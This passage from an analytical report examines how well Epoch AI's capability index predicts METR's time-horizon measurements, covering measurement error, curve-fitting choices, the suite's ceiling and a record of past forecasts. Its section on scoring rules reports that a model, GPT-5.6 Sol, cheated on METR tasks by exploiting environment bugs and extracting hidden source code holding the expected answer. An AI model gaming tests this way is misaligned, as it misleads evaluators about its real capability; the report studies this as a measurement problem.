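These intervals exaggerate the problem for validating an index, though, because only errors that differ from model to model distort the comparison. METR calculates the intervals by resampling tasks at random, and a sample with unusually easy long tasks lengthens every model's horizon at once. Kwa and colleagues therefore describe the errors as highly correlated between models. If the suite made every horizon 50% too long, the regression line would move up, but its slope and R² would stay the same.

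METR ran five models on the TH1.0 tasks with both its old and new evaluation software, which gives a rough idea of how large measurement errors in the time horizon are. GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The other two changed by less than 10%. The typical gap is a factor of 1.28, which suggests that a single measurement is off by a factor of about 1.2. This estimate includes error from chance and software, but not from other sources, such as a set of tasks that happens to suit one developer's models.

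The human times add errors of their own. In its March 2026 analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR estimates that 80% of individual human times lie within a factor of about 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates within a factor of 4. These errors don't cancel out at the top of the range, because the tasks with the longest recorded times will disproportionately be ones whose times came out too long by chance. The strongest models therefore get credit for tasks that are shorter than recorded.

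To estimate how errors in the task lengths affect the horizons, METR added more random error, recorded how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. This lowered the estimated horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 from about 12 hours to 7.6. The horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5 hardly changed.

METR also excludes failed attempts from its task lengths, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task. However, someone who gives up after three hours provides some evidence that the task takes longer than that. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed attempts lengthens the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

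The doubling time, by contrast, changed by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. Errors of this type matter a lot for converting an ECI into hours, but much less for testing whether the two measures agree. A bias that ErnestScribbler could not test may be an exception. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short relative to the others, and so are the horizons of the strongest models.

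### Choices in the curve fit

Until March 2026, METR's fitting procedure penalized steep success curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow. The shallower curves crossed 50% at a shorter task length for weak models and a longer one for strong models. This exaggerated the slope of any line relating the horizons to the ECI.

METR has corrected this mistake, but other choices in the analysis have similar effects:

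| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty (the March 2026 correction) | Up to 20% shorter |
| Using another reasonable success curve | Up to 35% shorter |
| Capping all task lengths at 8 hours | 10% to 15% shorter |
| Correcting for noise in human times | About 30% shorter, but anywhere from 0% to 60% |

All four changes shorten the horizons of the strongest models most. If METR's remaining choices do overstate those horizons most, a doubling of the horizon takes more ECI points than the published values suggest. METR notes that estimates from reasonable alternative choices generally fall within its confidence intervals, but those intervals are very wide.

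The success curve can even lower a model's estimated horizon when its performance improves. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded in every attempt at tasks shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a few failures there make the whole fitted curve shallower. The shallower curve then crosses 50% at a longer task length, where there are few tasks to constrain it.

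### How one scoring rule changes a horizon 24-fold

In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on how one scores these attempts:

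| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. At 4.5 ECI points per doubling, that is about 21 points, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. By comparison, the typical residual in the regressions is a factor of only 1.5. On the seven-model line fitted earlier, an ECI of 160 corresponds to a time horizon of 26 hours, so the scoring rule alone could put a model at that level well below or far above the line.

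None of the rules is clearly right. We can't tell from a cheating attempt whether the model could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a failure assumes the model couldn't, and counting it as a success rewards something the task was not meant to test. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, and it considers none of the three figures a robust measurement.

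### What measurement error does to the comparison

Random error in either the horizons or the ECI scatters the points around the regression line and lowers R². Error in the horizons leaves the slope unchanged on average, but error in the ECI flattens it, because the models with the highest ECIs will include some whose scores are too high by chance, and their horizons will be shorter than we would expect from those scores.

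The standard formula for the loss of correlation, called attenuation, uses the reliability of each measure. Reliability is the share of the variance in the measured values that comes from real differences and not from noise:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

ECI and log horizon had a correlation of 0.63 among the eleven models released between April and September 2025. These models' horizons have a standard deviation of about 0.75 doublings (a variance of 0.57). METR's usual 95% error bars, a factor of 2 each way, correspond to noise with a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings (a variance of 0.26). If all of this noise differed from model to model, the reliability of the horizons would be 1 − 0.26/0.57, or 0.54.

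The ECI is more reliable than the time horizon. The published interval for o3 suggests a standard error of about 1 point, and the eleven models have a standard deviation of 3 points, so the ECI's reliability is 1 − 1/9, or 0.89. The time horizon's reliability is 0.54, so if the true correlation were perfect, the observed correlation would be only √(0.54 × 0.89), or 0.69. Dividing the observed 0.63 by 0.69 gives an estimated true correlation of 0.91.

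That is probably too generous, since much of METR's error is common to all models. Using the factor of 1.2 from the software comparison instead raises the reliability of the horizons to 0.89 and lowers the corrected correlation to 0.71. So measurement error could explain anywhere from a little to most of the disagreement among these models. With so few models, sampling error makes the answer even less certain.

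The wider sample of 26 models is much less sensitive to noise. Its horizons have a standard deviation of about 1.8 doublings, so their reliability is 0.92 even under the larger noise estimate. The ECI's reliability is 0.98. With these reliabilities, a perfect relationship would appear as an R² of about 0.90, and the observed value was 0.89. METR's horizons are therefore reliable enough for a comparison over this range. An R² of 0.99 in such a sample would be higher than independent errors of this size allow, which would suggest that most of the error is shared between models or that the particular sample makes the fit look better than it is.

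The fitted slope shrinks in proportion to the reliability of the predictor, so each doubling of the time horizon appears to take more ECI points than it does. With a reliability of 0.98, a true rate of 4.5 points per doubling would appear as 4.6. In the narrow sample it would appear as 5.1, and extrapolating from those models would predict horizons that are too short for stronger models.

### The ceiling

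These formulas assume equal noise everywhere, but that assumption fails when models solve nearly the whole suite. In its February progress report, METR (2026) described the enlarged suite as nearly saturated only weeks after releasing it.

Suppose two models have true horizons of 20 and 80 hours. Both will complete most of METR's tasks, and the suite has no tasks long enough to show that one model's horizon is four times the other's. If a researcher records both as "at least 16 hours" but treats them as exactly 16, the line relating horizon to index score will bend downwards at the top, and the researcher will conclude that the index overrates strong models. Leaving both models out avoids this bias but narrows the range. A censored regression can include them by treating 16 hours as a lower bound, but it still can't show whether the line stays straight above 16 hours.

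The ceiling may also affect which models appear in a comparison. METR publishes a horizon once a model is public and it has an estimate it is confident in. By September 2026 it had not published one for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR cites limited capacity as a reason for gaps in its coverage, but if some models are missing because their horizons are hard to measure, the overlap sample will lack the models needed to test the line at its upper end.

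METR released new measurements in November 2026, and the full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. These additions should help with the ceiling, but the change to TH1.1 already moved individual horizons by as much as 57%, so the same models need to be compared on both suites before the new values are pooled with older ones.

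### Does difficulty rise steadily with human time?

METR's equation assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an AI model by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their starting point was a version of METR's curve in which all AI models share one steepness, since this predicts new results better than giving each model its own. They then replaced the logarithm of time with a flexible function f:

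log-odds of success = α − β × f(log₂ t)

Here α is the AI model's ability, t is the human time and β is the shared steepness. Log-odds is another name for the logit. The function f, which converts human time into difficulty, is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces. Nguyen and Fithian required only that it never fall as tasks get longer. If f were a straight line, METR's assumption would be correct.

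Their second statistical model is a full item response model. Each task's difficulty is the value that f gives for its length, adjusted for its family of similar tasks and for the task itself. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ greatly in difficulty for AI. The model also accounts for the tendency of repeated attempts at a task to end the same way. If attempts were independent, about 60% of sets of repeated attempts would be all successes or all failures, but the actual share is 83%. Eight attempts at one task thus provide much less information than eight attempts at different tasks.

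Nguyen and Fithian compared the methods by cross-validation, leaving out a fifth of the 79 task families at a time. They used four scores. The log score and the Brier score evaluate all the predicted probabilities. The other two evaluate the 50% and 80% horizons directly, by penalising failures on tasks shorter than the horizon and successes on longer ones. They applied each score with three ways of weighting the tasks, and both new methods did better than the starting point in all twelve comparisons.

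The fitted f is close to a straight line over most of its range, but it is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a 30-minute task in this suite is hardly more difficult for an AI model than a 2-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. Some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals. For the strongest models, the old and new curves are nearly identical. For most individual models, the improvement is too small to distinguish from chance, so the evidence comes mainly from pooling all 26 models.

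The flat stretch matters for the regression on the ECI because it includes GPT-4, which largely determined the slope in the small samples examined earlier. If a slight change in ability can move a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30, then GPT-4's horizon is a poor basis for estimating the number of ECI points per doubling.

### Are both measures just ability scores?

Nguyen and Fithian also linearly rescaled the ability estimates α from their item response model to fit the logarithms of METR's published horizons, without converting the estimates into task lengths. The fit was almost perfect, with an R² of 0.996. Some agreement is unsurprising, because both sets of numbers come from the same test results and the rescaling was chosen to fit. But the rescaled abilities were visibly closer to METR's horizons than the horizons from Nguyen and Fithian's own, better-fitting method were.

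This is because METR's method also estimates a model's ability from its results on every task, then converts that ability into a task length by assuming that f is straight. The flat stretch affects only part of the suite, so it distorts the ability estimate only a little. It distorts the conversion into minutes more. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that METR's method may measure a different kind of capability from the one its name suggests.

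A short calculation shows how little the length of the individual tasks matters once the curve's steepness is fixed. The best-fitting ability is then the one for which

Σ w × (predicted success rate) = Σ w × (observed success rate)

where both sums run over all tasks and w is the weight of each task. The observed results enter only through their weighted total. Suppose one model fails only the longest tasks, and another fails a mixture of short and long ones but has the same total. They will get exactly the same horizon.

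METR's own fits let the steepness vary, so this is only approximately true of its published values. *How to game the METR plot* (2025), by the LessWrong writer shash42, recovered METR's exponential trend from each model's overall accuracy, the distribution of task lengths and a fixed steepness, without using results on individual tasks. A METR employee, replying in a personal capacity, similarly attributed the trend to task lengths being spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale and raw scores rising at a roughly steady rate.

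The ECI summarises how well a model does on Epoch AI's benchmarks, and the log horizon is very nearly a summary of how well it does on METR's tasks. A high R² between the ECI and the log horizon shows that models that do well on one set of tasks tend to do well on the other, which is useful convergent evidence for the index. It is weak evidence about task length itself, because R² would be almost as high if the human times in the middle of the suite were badly wrong. One could test this by regressing the log-odds of METR's average success rates on the ECI. If the success rates fit as well as the horizons do, the human times contribute nothing to the agreement.

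The finding also means that if the ECI has a straight-line relation to METR's published horizons, its relation to the corrected ones must bend. The corrected horizons would rise from 3 to 30 minutes within a few ECI points, and each later doubling would take more points.

Tasks in METR's suite that take people longer are still clearly harder for AI, and Kwa and colleagues found an R² of 0.83 between log human time and average success. A commenter on shash42's post repeated the calculation without the tasks that take people only seconds and got about 0.5, with almost the same slope. One of METR's researchers replied that a narrower range of lengths lowers R², and that METR had built the short tasks partly for this reason.

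The suite has no data beyond 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for difficulty to keep rising at the same rate past that point, and f could just as well be flat or steep for tasks that take weeks. The forecast of a 17-week horizon from a future capability score depends entirely on this untested range.

### Outside software

The conversion into hours would at least be meaningful in general if human time predicted AI success in every field, but the evidence for that is mixed. In METR's 2025 study of other domains, Kwa and Vincent Cheng found that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use were much shorter. Nguyen and Fithian note that the study found only a low correlation between human time and AI success for video understanding, and that Kwa and Cheng questioned whether a horizon was a sound measure there.

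A horizon becomes almost meaningless when the success curve is nearly flat. Suppose a model's success rate rises from 50% to 55% on tasks near its horizon length. With a steepness of 0.6 per doubling, which is realistic for software, the horizon lengthens by 26%. With a steepness of 0.1, the same improvement makes the horizon four times as long, which would look like a breakthrough.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens et al., 2026) studied AI automation using thousands of workers' evaluations of labour-market tasks. According to Nguyen and Fithian's summary, its results show that the time a task takes a human is a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant work. The link can fail even within software. OpenAI found that models' success on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, did not correlate with a job's price, which should be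 a decent proxy for the hours it takes. Kwa writes in the METR note that he still doesn't know why.

METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement, and models did poorly on some of them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Even if the ECI matched METR's software horizons perfectly, there would still be reason to doubt that it predicts the length of judgement tasks a model can handle.

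### Could training move the measure?

shash42's main complaint is that a developer could lengthen its models' horizons without making them more capable in general. During 2025 the leading models had horizons of roughly one to four hours, and TH1.0 contained only 14 tasks of that length. Public descriptions reveal the topics, many of which are cybersecurity contests and machine-learning problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved around 60% of the one-to-two-hour tasks but none of the six that take two to four hours, and most of those six were cybersecurity contests. A developer that trained on such contests could gain one or two extra successes, and with so few tasks the horizon would rise noticeably.

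This can happen without any intention to cheat, because developers want models that are good at coding and security anyway. METR adds that developers train on automatically graded work, which makes it hard to build such tasks without overestimating performance in real work.

The effect on a comparison with the ECI depends on how specific the training is. If it improves only the skills in METR's suite, the model will lie above the regression line, and someone who checks the residuals carefully may notice. Training that improves checkable coding and mathematics in general will instead move the model up along the line, so its residual won't show the effect.

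To look for a sign of such training, METR recalculated the horizons without the 34 public tasks. Most models' horizons changed by no more than 5% to 10%, but Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to 7.2. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which it did far better than Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR found no sign of memorisation and thinks the model is just very good at optimisation problems. Even if METR is right, removing those few tasks lowers the model's horizon by about three quarters of a doubling, which is equivalent to more than 3 ECI points.

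## Has the index predicted time horizons before they were measured?

Between December 2025 and spring 2026, forecasters used the ECI or a closely related index at least three times to predict horizons that METR had not yet published. Five of the predictions can be checked against values METR published later. They were off by factors of 1.3 to 1.9, typically about 1.7, which is slightly worse than the factor of 1.5 found in the regressions. Extending METR's own trend by date, without using any benchmark, would have been about as accurate.

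Predicting an unpublished value is harder than fitting a line to known ones, partly because the fitted line is already tuned to the known values. The researcher also makes choices such as which AI models to include, which benchmarks to use and how much weight to give recent models. Two options for each give eight possible fits, and a researcher can easily settle in good faith on the one with the tidiest plot. Publishing a prediction fixes these choices before the answer is known.

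Predicting a model's time horizon before METR measures it also avoids the circularity in recent editions of the ECI, which include METR's horizons among their inputs. A horizon that has not yet been measured cannot have affected the model's index value.

Anyone who uses the index to estimate what a new model can do also faces practical problems that hardly affect a fit to old data. The model's index value has to rely on the few scores available at launch, many of them chosen by its developer, and METR may change its task suite before it publishes a result.

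### December 2025: one chart and three models

In December 2025, Epoch AI published a chart that used the ECI to predict time horizons. Mordi, who summarised the chart for a news site, reports an R² of 0.92 and predictions of about 4.9 hours for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 2.6 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Mordi does not say how many models were in the fit. The public tables compared earlier share 25 models, excluding Claude Opus 4.5, so the fit may have included about that many.

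The predictions came before the measurements. Dan (2025) listed the same three figures in *2025-12-14 Daily Ai News* on 14 December. According to its log, METR added Claude Opus 4.5 on 19 December, Gemini 3 Pro on 3 February and GPT-5.2 on 4 February.

The gap between the predictions gives a rough estimate of the slope of the line behind the chart. The predictions, 2.6 and 4.9 hours, are 0.91 doublings apart. Epoch AI's tables put Claude Opus 4.5 at about 150 and Gemini 3 Pro at about 154, so the slope is 4.4 ECI points per doubling, close to the 4.5 in Ho and colleagues' formula.

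METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The prediction was too low by a factor of 1.9, although it lies inside that wide interval. The prediction for GPT-5.2 was also too low by a factor of 1.9, based on the METR value of 6.6 hours reported by Akimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal*.

The predicted order was only partly right. On TH1.1, GPT-5.2 had a longer horizon (6.6 hours) than Claude Opus 4.5 (5.3 hours), as predicted. But Gemini 3 Pro, which the chart put first, did not lead. METR had already added Gemini 3 Pro before its next results on 20 February, and Akimov treats GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours as the record until then.

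Gemini 3 Pro's predicted horizon was only 1.4 times as long as GPT-5.2's. If each model's horizon differs from the line by the usual factor of about 1.5, the model with the longer predicted horizon will actually have the longer one only about 72% of the time when the gap is that size. Mordi was therefore too confident in writing that Gemini 3 Pro kept its lead even after accounting for the uncertainty bars.

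The index value was also uncertain. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. At 4.5 points per doubling of the time horizon, this turns the prediction of 4.9 hours into a range from 3.4 to 9.6 hours, before allowing for scatter around the line.

The two low predictions probably have different causes. For GPT-5.2, much of the error may come from the change of task suite. Epoch AI had only TH1.0 horizons in December, whereas METR measured GPT-5.2 on TH1.1. GPT-5's measured horizon was 55% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1.0. If the same was true of GPT-5.2, its horizon on TH1.0 would have been about 4.3 hours, and the prediction of 3.5 hours would have been low by a factor of only 1.2.

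This cannot explain the error for Claude Opus 4.5, because METR's first value for that model came from the old suite. The model's success curve was unusually flat, meaning that it did well on long tasks for a model that also failed a fair number of short ones. METR put its 80% horizon at only 27 minutes, about an eleventh of its 50% horizon, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found 50% horizons four to six times as long as 80% horizons. Dividing the predicted 50% horizon of 2.6 hours by four to six gives an 80% horizon of 26 to 39 minutes, which includes the measured value. The index may therefore have placed the model's general ability about right, but its single number per model contains no information about the steepness of the success curve.

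### February 2026: an extended index

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. An independent forecaster on an online forum used an extended ECI to predict both models' time horizons. gentic.news' *AI's Time Horizon Expands* (2026) covered the analysis on 16 February, four days before METR published its values.

Some recent models had results only on benchmarks that the index lacked, so the forecaster added four: SWE-bench Pro (software problems), ARC-AGI-2 (the harder successor to the ARC-AGI puzzles), GDPval-AA (professional office work) and Terminal-Bench 2.0 (tasks done through a computer's command line). The refitted index used ten benchmarks, all either difficult reasoning tests or tests of AI agents.

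The next step was a regression of METR's horizons on the new capability scores, with separate lines for 50% and 80%. It used eight models, all released in 2025 after o3, and gave each this weight:

w = 1 + normalised capability

If normalised capability runs from 0 to 1, the strongest model counts twice as much as the weakest, because a new model was expected to resemble recent models more than older ones. The line fitted GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 very well, while Gemini 3 Pro's measured horizon was 18.5% below its fitted value. A good fit was not hard to achieve with eight models and so many choices.

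The new models' own scores were the weak point. GPT-5.3-Codex had results on three of the benchmarks and Claude Opus 4.6 on four, but they shared only Terminal-Bench 2.0, where GPT-5.3-Codex scored 65% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63%. Otherwise, their relative positions depended on the estimated difficulties of different benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6's predicted horizon was very long because it had done extremely well on ARC-AGI-2, which had the highest estimated difficulty in the fit.

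The forecaster had also polled Twitter followers, whose guesses averaged 7.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.7 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The regression's estimate was roughly the same as theirs for GPT-5.3-Codex but far higher for Claude Opus 4.6. The forecaster did not believe the higher estimate and ultimately predicted 8.7 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.25 for GPT-5.3-Codex.

One reason for doubt was that developers choose which results to publish at launch, whereas the ECI's equation treats missing scores as missing by chance. Suppose ten benchmarks each imply a different ECI for the same model, with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer publishes only the best four, the average of those four will be about 4.5 points too high, enough to double the predicted horizon. This bias is smaller for older models, because independent evaluators such as Epoch AI have often tested them on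 benchmarks that the developers left out.

A few days later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with scores on many of these benchmarks. When the forecaster refitted the index, the results changed substantially, even though the two earlier models had no new scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro had done so well on ARC-AGI-2 that the benchmark's estimated difficulty fell, which lowered the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. The estimated difficulty of SWE-bench Pro rose, which raised the estimate for GPT-5.3-Codex, and that model ended up slightly ahead. The predicted time horizon for Gemini 3.1 Pro was 11 hours.

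An invented example shows how a single model can do this. Suppose a new benchmark has a slope of 0.10, and the only two models with results on it have an ECI of 150 and score 20%. Rearranging the index's equation gives the benchmark's difficulty:

D = C − ln(s/(1 − s))/α = 150 + 1.39/0.10 = 163.9

Model A then scores 70%, which implies an ECI of 172.3 if this is its only result. Model B later scores 80% on the same benchmark, but its many other results put its ECI at 155. Model B's score therefore implies a benchmark difficulty of 155 − 13.9, or 141.1. A simple average of the three difficulty estimates is 156.3, which is 7.6 points lower than before. Model A's implied ECI falls by the same amount, to 164.8, and its predicted horizon falls to less than a third of its earlier value.

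The real fit does not take simple averages, and results on other benchmarks limit how far a model's index score can move. But Claude Opus 4.6 had only four benchmark scores, and few other models had results on the newest tests, so these limits were weak.

On 20 February, METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at 14.5 hours and GPT-5.3-Codex at 6.5, according to Akimov. The forecaster's personal predictions were too low by a factor of 1.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and too high by a factor of 1.3 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The original regression had correctly put Claude Opus 4.6 well ahead. Both the discount for selective publication and the refit moved the forecast away from the result. (The refit carries the same date as METR's values, so only the original analysis clearly came first.)

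The second reason for the discount also proved misleading. In the eight-model fit, Anthropic's models had tended to have slightly shorter time horizons than predicted, while several of OpenAI's had longer ones, but this time the pattern reversed. Eight models were too few to estimate such corrections, though one pair of models does not show that making them is a bad idea.

METR's value for Claude Opus 4.6 is uncertain. The March 2026 correction lowered it to about 12 hours, which reduces the error of the 8.7-hour prediction to a factor of 1.4. The lower estimates from METR's robustness checks, 7.2 and 7.6 hours, are below the prediction.

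### Spring 2026: Anthropic's internal index

Anthropic's version of the ECI should be a better predictor because it includes internal benchmarks, so a new Claude model's score does not have to depend on a handful of published results. Anthropic publishes the scores only as a plot, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* uses values read off the image and fits the logarithm of METR's time horizons to them.

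The fit for the 50% horizon had an R² above 0.99. The post does not state how many models it used. It gives these predictions for two models:

| AI model | Predicted 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 2.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 5.5 hours |

The post has no date, but it describes METR's results for both models as still to come. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May 2026, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. The consultant had warned that the suite might not be able to measure a horizon this long.

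The result is consistent with the prediction of 40.3 hours, but it would have been equally consistent with a prediction of 20 or 200 hours. Only a prediction below 16 hours would have conflicted with it, so the result is weak support for the forecast.

The 80% horizon is a better test because METR has many more tasks near that length. METR put the horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes, so the prediction of 5.5 hours was too high by a factor of 1.8. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the measured value as 4 hours, which would reduce the error to a factor of 1.4.

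The 80% result also gives some indirect evidence that the 50% prediction of 40.3 hours was too high. In the consultant's forecast, the 50% horizon is about 7.3 times the 80% horizon. Applying that ratio to the measured 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes gives a 50% horizon of about 23 hours. Even a success curve as flat as that of Claude Opus 4.5 would give only about 33 hours. However, if the 80% horizon is Naam's figure of 4 hours, the flat curve would give 43 hours.

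These errors are much larger than an R² above 0.99 would suggest. If the models in the fit had horizons as varied as those of the 26 models examined earlier, that R² would imply a typical error of only about 13% around the 50% line. That is probably less than METR's measurement noise alone, so the fit looks better than it is. The R² also describes the 50% line, while the usable test concerns the 80% line. Both predictions are for models at the top of the range, where a small error in the slope has its largest effect.

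Anthropic also confused two releases of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could have misled other users of the plot. In the version published with Claude Mythos Preview, it gave the value of 130 to the October 2024 release, whereas Epoch AI gives it to the June release. Anthropic corrected this in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7. If GPT-5 remained the other anchor, a model with a correct ECI of 158.3 would have appeared at about 160.3. The mistake only stretches and shifts the scale, so a line fitted to the mislabelled values would compensate for it. But applying Epoch AI's public rate for converting ECI to time horizon would have made that model's predicted horizon about 35% too long.

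A separate dispute is about what the 80% horizon means. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long, because METR does not model how much tasks of the same length vary in difficulty. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of success on a typical one-hour task, which is log-odds of 1.39. If half of one-hour tasks are easier by 2 units of log-odds and half are harder by 2, the model succeeds on 97% of the easier tasks and 35% of the harder ones. Its average is 66%, so tasks would have to be shorter than an hour for it to reach 80% overall.

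This criticism does not affect the test of the prediction, because the consultant was predicting the number METR would publish, using METR's definition. But the criticism does mean that a correct prediction would not have shown how long a task the model could complete reliably.

The forecast for Claude Opus 4.7 remains untested, as METR had published no horizon for that model by September 2026.

### Comparison with a forecast by date

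An index that predicts horizons to within a factor of two is useful only if a simpler method does worse. The obvious simpler method is to extrapolate from the longest horizon METR has published so far to the new model's release date. The calculations below use a doubling time of 131 days, METR's TH1.1 estimate for the period since 2023. The reanalysis that criticises METR's 80% horizons gives a similar doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

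In early December 2025, the longest published horizon was that of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, released in November. METR estimated it at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and described the model as on trend. Extending the trend from that estimate gives forecasts of 2.7 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, released at almost the same time, 2.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released a few days later, and 3.0 hours for GPT-5.2, released about three weeks later. These forecasts use METR's estimate of a 131-day doubling time, which did not exist yet in December, but the older figure of 165 days would change them by less than 3%.

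By mid-February, the record time horizon was GPT-5.2's 6.6 hours. Extrapolating 56 days ahead gives 8.9 hours for both Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex. For Claude Mythos Preview, extrapolating two months from Claude Opus 4.6's corrected 12 hours gives about 16.5 hours.

The 80% horizon is harder to estimate because two methods give different results. Dividing 16.5 hours by the usual factor of four to six gives 2.8 to 4.1 hours. Starting from the 32-minute 80% horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which was several months old by then, gives only 1.1 hours.

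| Basis of the index forecast | AI model | Index forecast (hours) | METR's first value (hours) | Error of index forecast | Date-only forecast (hours) | Error of date-only forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's chart, R² 0.92 | Gemini 3 Pro | 4.9 | below 6.6 | – | 2.7 | – |
| Epoch AI's chart | GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 | 1.9 too low | 3.0 | 2.2 too low |
| Epoch AI's chart | Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.6 | 4.8 | 1.9 too low | 2.8 | 1.7 too low |
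| Extended ECI, 8 models, adjusted by hand | Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.7 | 14.5 | 1.7 too low | 8.9 | 1.6 too low |
| Extended ECI, adjusted by hand | GPT-5.3-Codex | 8.25 | 6.5 | 1.3 too high | 8.9 | 1.4 too high |
| Anthropic's index, R² above 0.99 | Claude Mythos Preview (50%) | 40.3 | at least 16 | – | 16.5 | – |
| Anthropic's index | Claude Mythos Preview (80%) | 5.5 | 3.1 | 1.8 too high | 1.1 to 4.1 | 2.8 too low to 1.3 too high |

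For the four 50% predictions with a measured value, the index is typically off by a factor of 1.69 and the date-only rule by a factor of 1.75. Four cases are far too few to show which method is more accurate when their errors are this similar. The February figures also include the forecaster's judgement, so they are not a pure test of the index.

The earlier analysis of 26 models suggested that the index would do better. With release date held fixed, the ECI accounted for 67% of the remaining variation in log horizons. If the same had held for these forecasts, the index's errors, measured in doublings, would have been a little over half as large as those of the date-only rule. However, the 26 models included many weak ones that were easy to separate from the leaders by their ECI scores. The forecasts cover only frontier models, which differ much less.

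The two methods also give similar answers because the ECI frontier rises steadily over time. Epoch AI finds that it rises 14 points a year. At 4.5 points per doubling of the time horizon, that implies a doubling about every 3.9 months, which is close to METR's own trend. For a typical frontier model, predicting the horizon from its ECI is therefore almost the same as predicting it from its release date.

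The index can improve on predictions from release dates when a model is well ahead of or behind the trend, or when several models are released together. The best example so far is GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, for which a rule based on dates predicts the same time horizon. METR's measured time horizons for the two differed by a factor of 2.2. The first version of the extended index ranked them correctly, but the second reversed the order, so even here the evidence for the index is weak.

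Index forecasts also require the model's benchmark scores, so forecasts based on date can be made earlier. Before Gemini 3 was released, Aigazine reported a date-based forecast of about 2.7 hours for the model's time horizon, with an 80% interval of 1.1 to 4.3 hours. That interval is symmetrical in hours. If it had been symmetrical in ratios, with the same lower limit, its upper limit would have been 6.6 hours.

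### Later forecasts

METR's later evaluations have provided few clear tests. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates in METR (2026) vary so much with the treatment of cheating that almost any prediction of 11 hours or more would be consistent with them. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) based its capability testing on five tasks, including a constrained contest to speed up the training of a small language model and a set of conceptual arguments.

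Naam reports that Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has used Anthropic's index to estimate that the strongest available models can handle tasks of 30 to 40 hours. The date-only rule gives nearly the same answer. Extending Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours to Claude Opus 5.5's release in late September 2026 gives about 40 hours. The longer tasks in METR's November update could show whether both estimates are roughly right, but not which method is better.

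The methods may diverge if the index speeds up. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and found that the company's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, so the estimate, like the February forecast, depends on which models are in the data.

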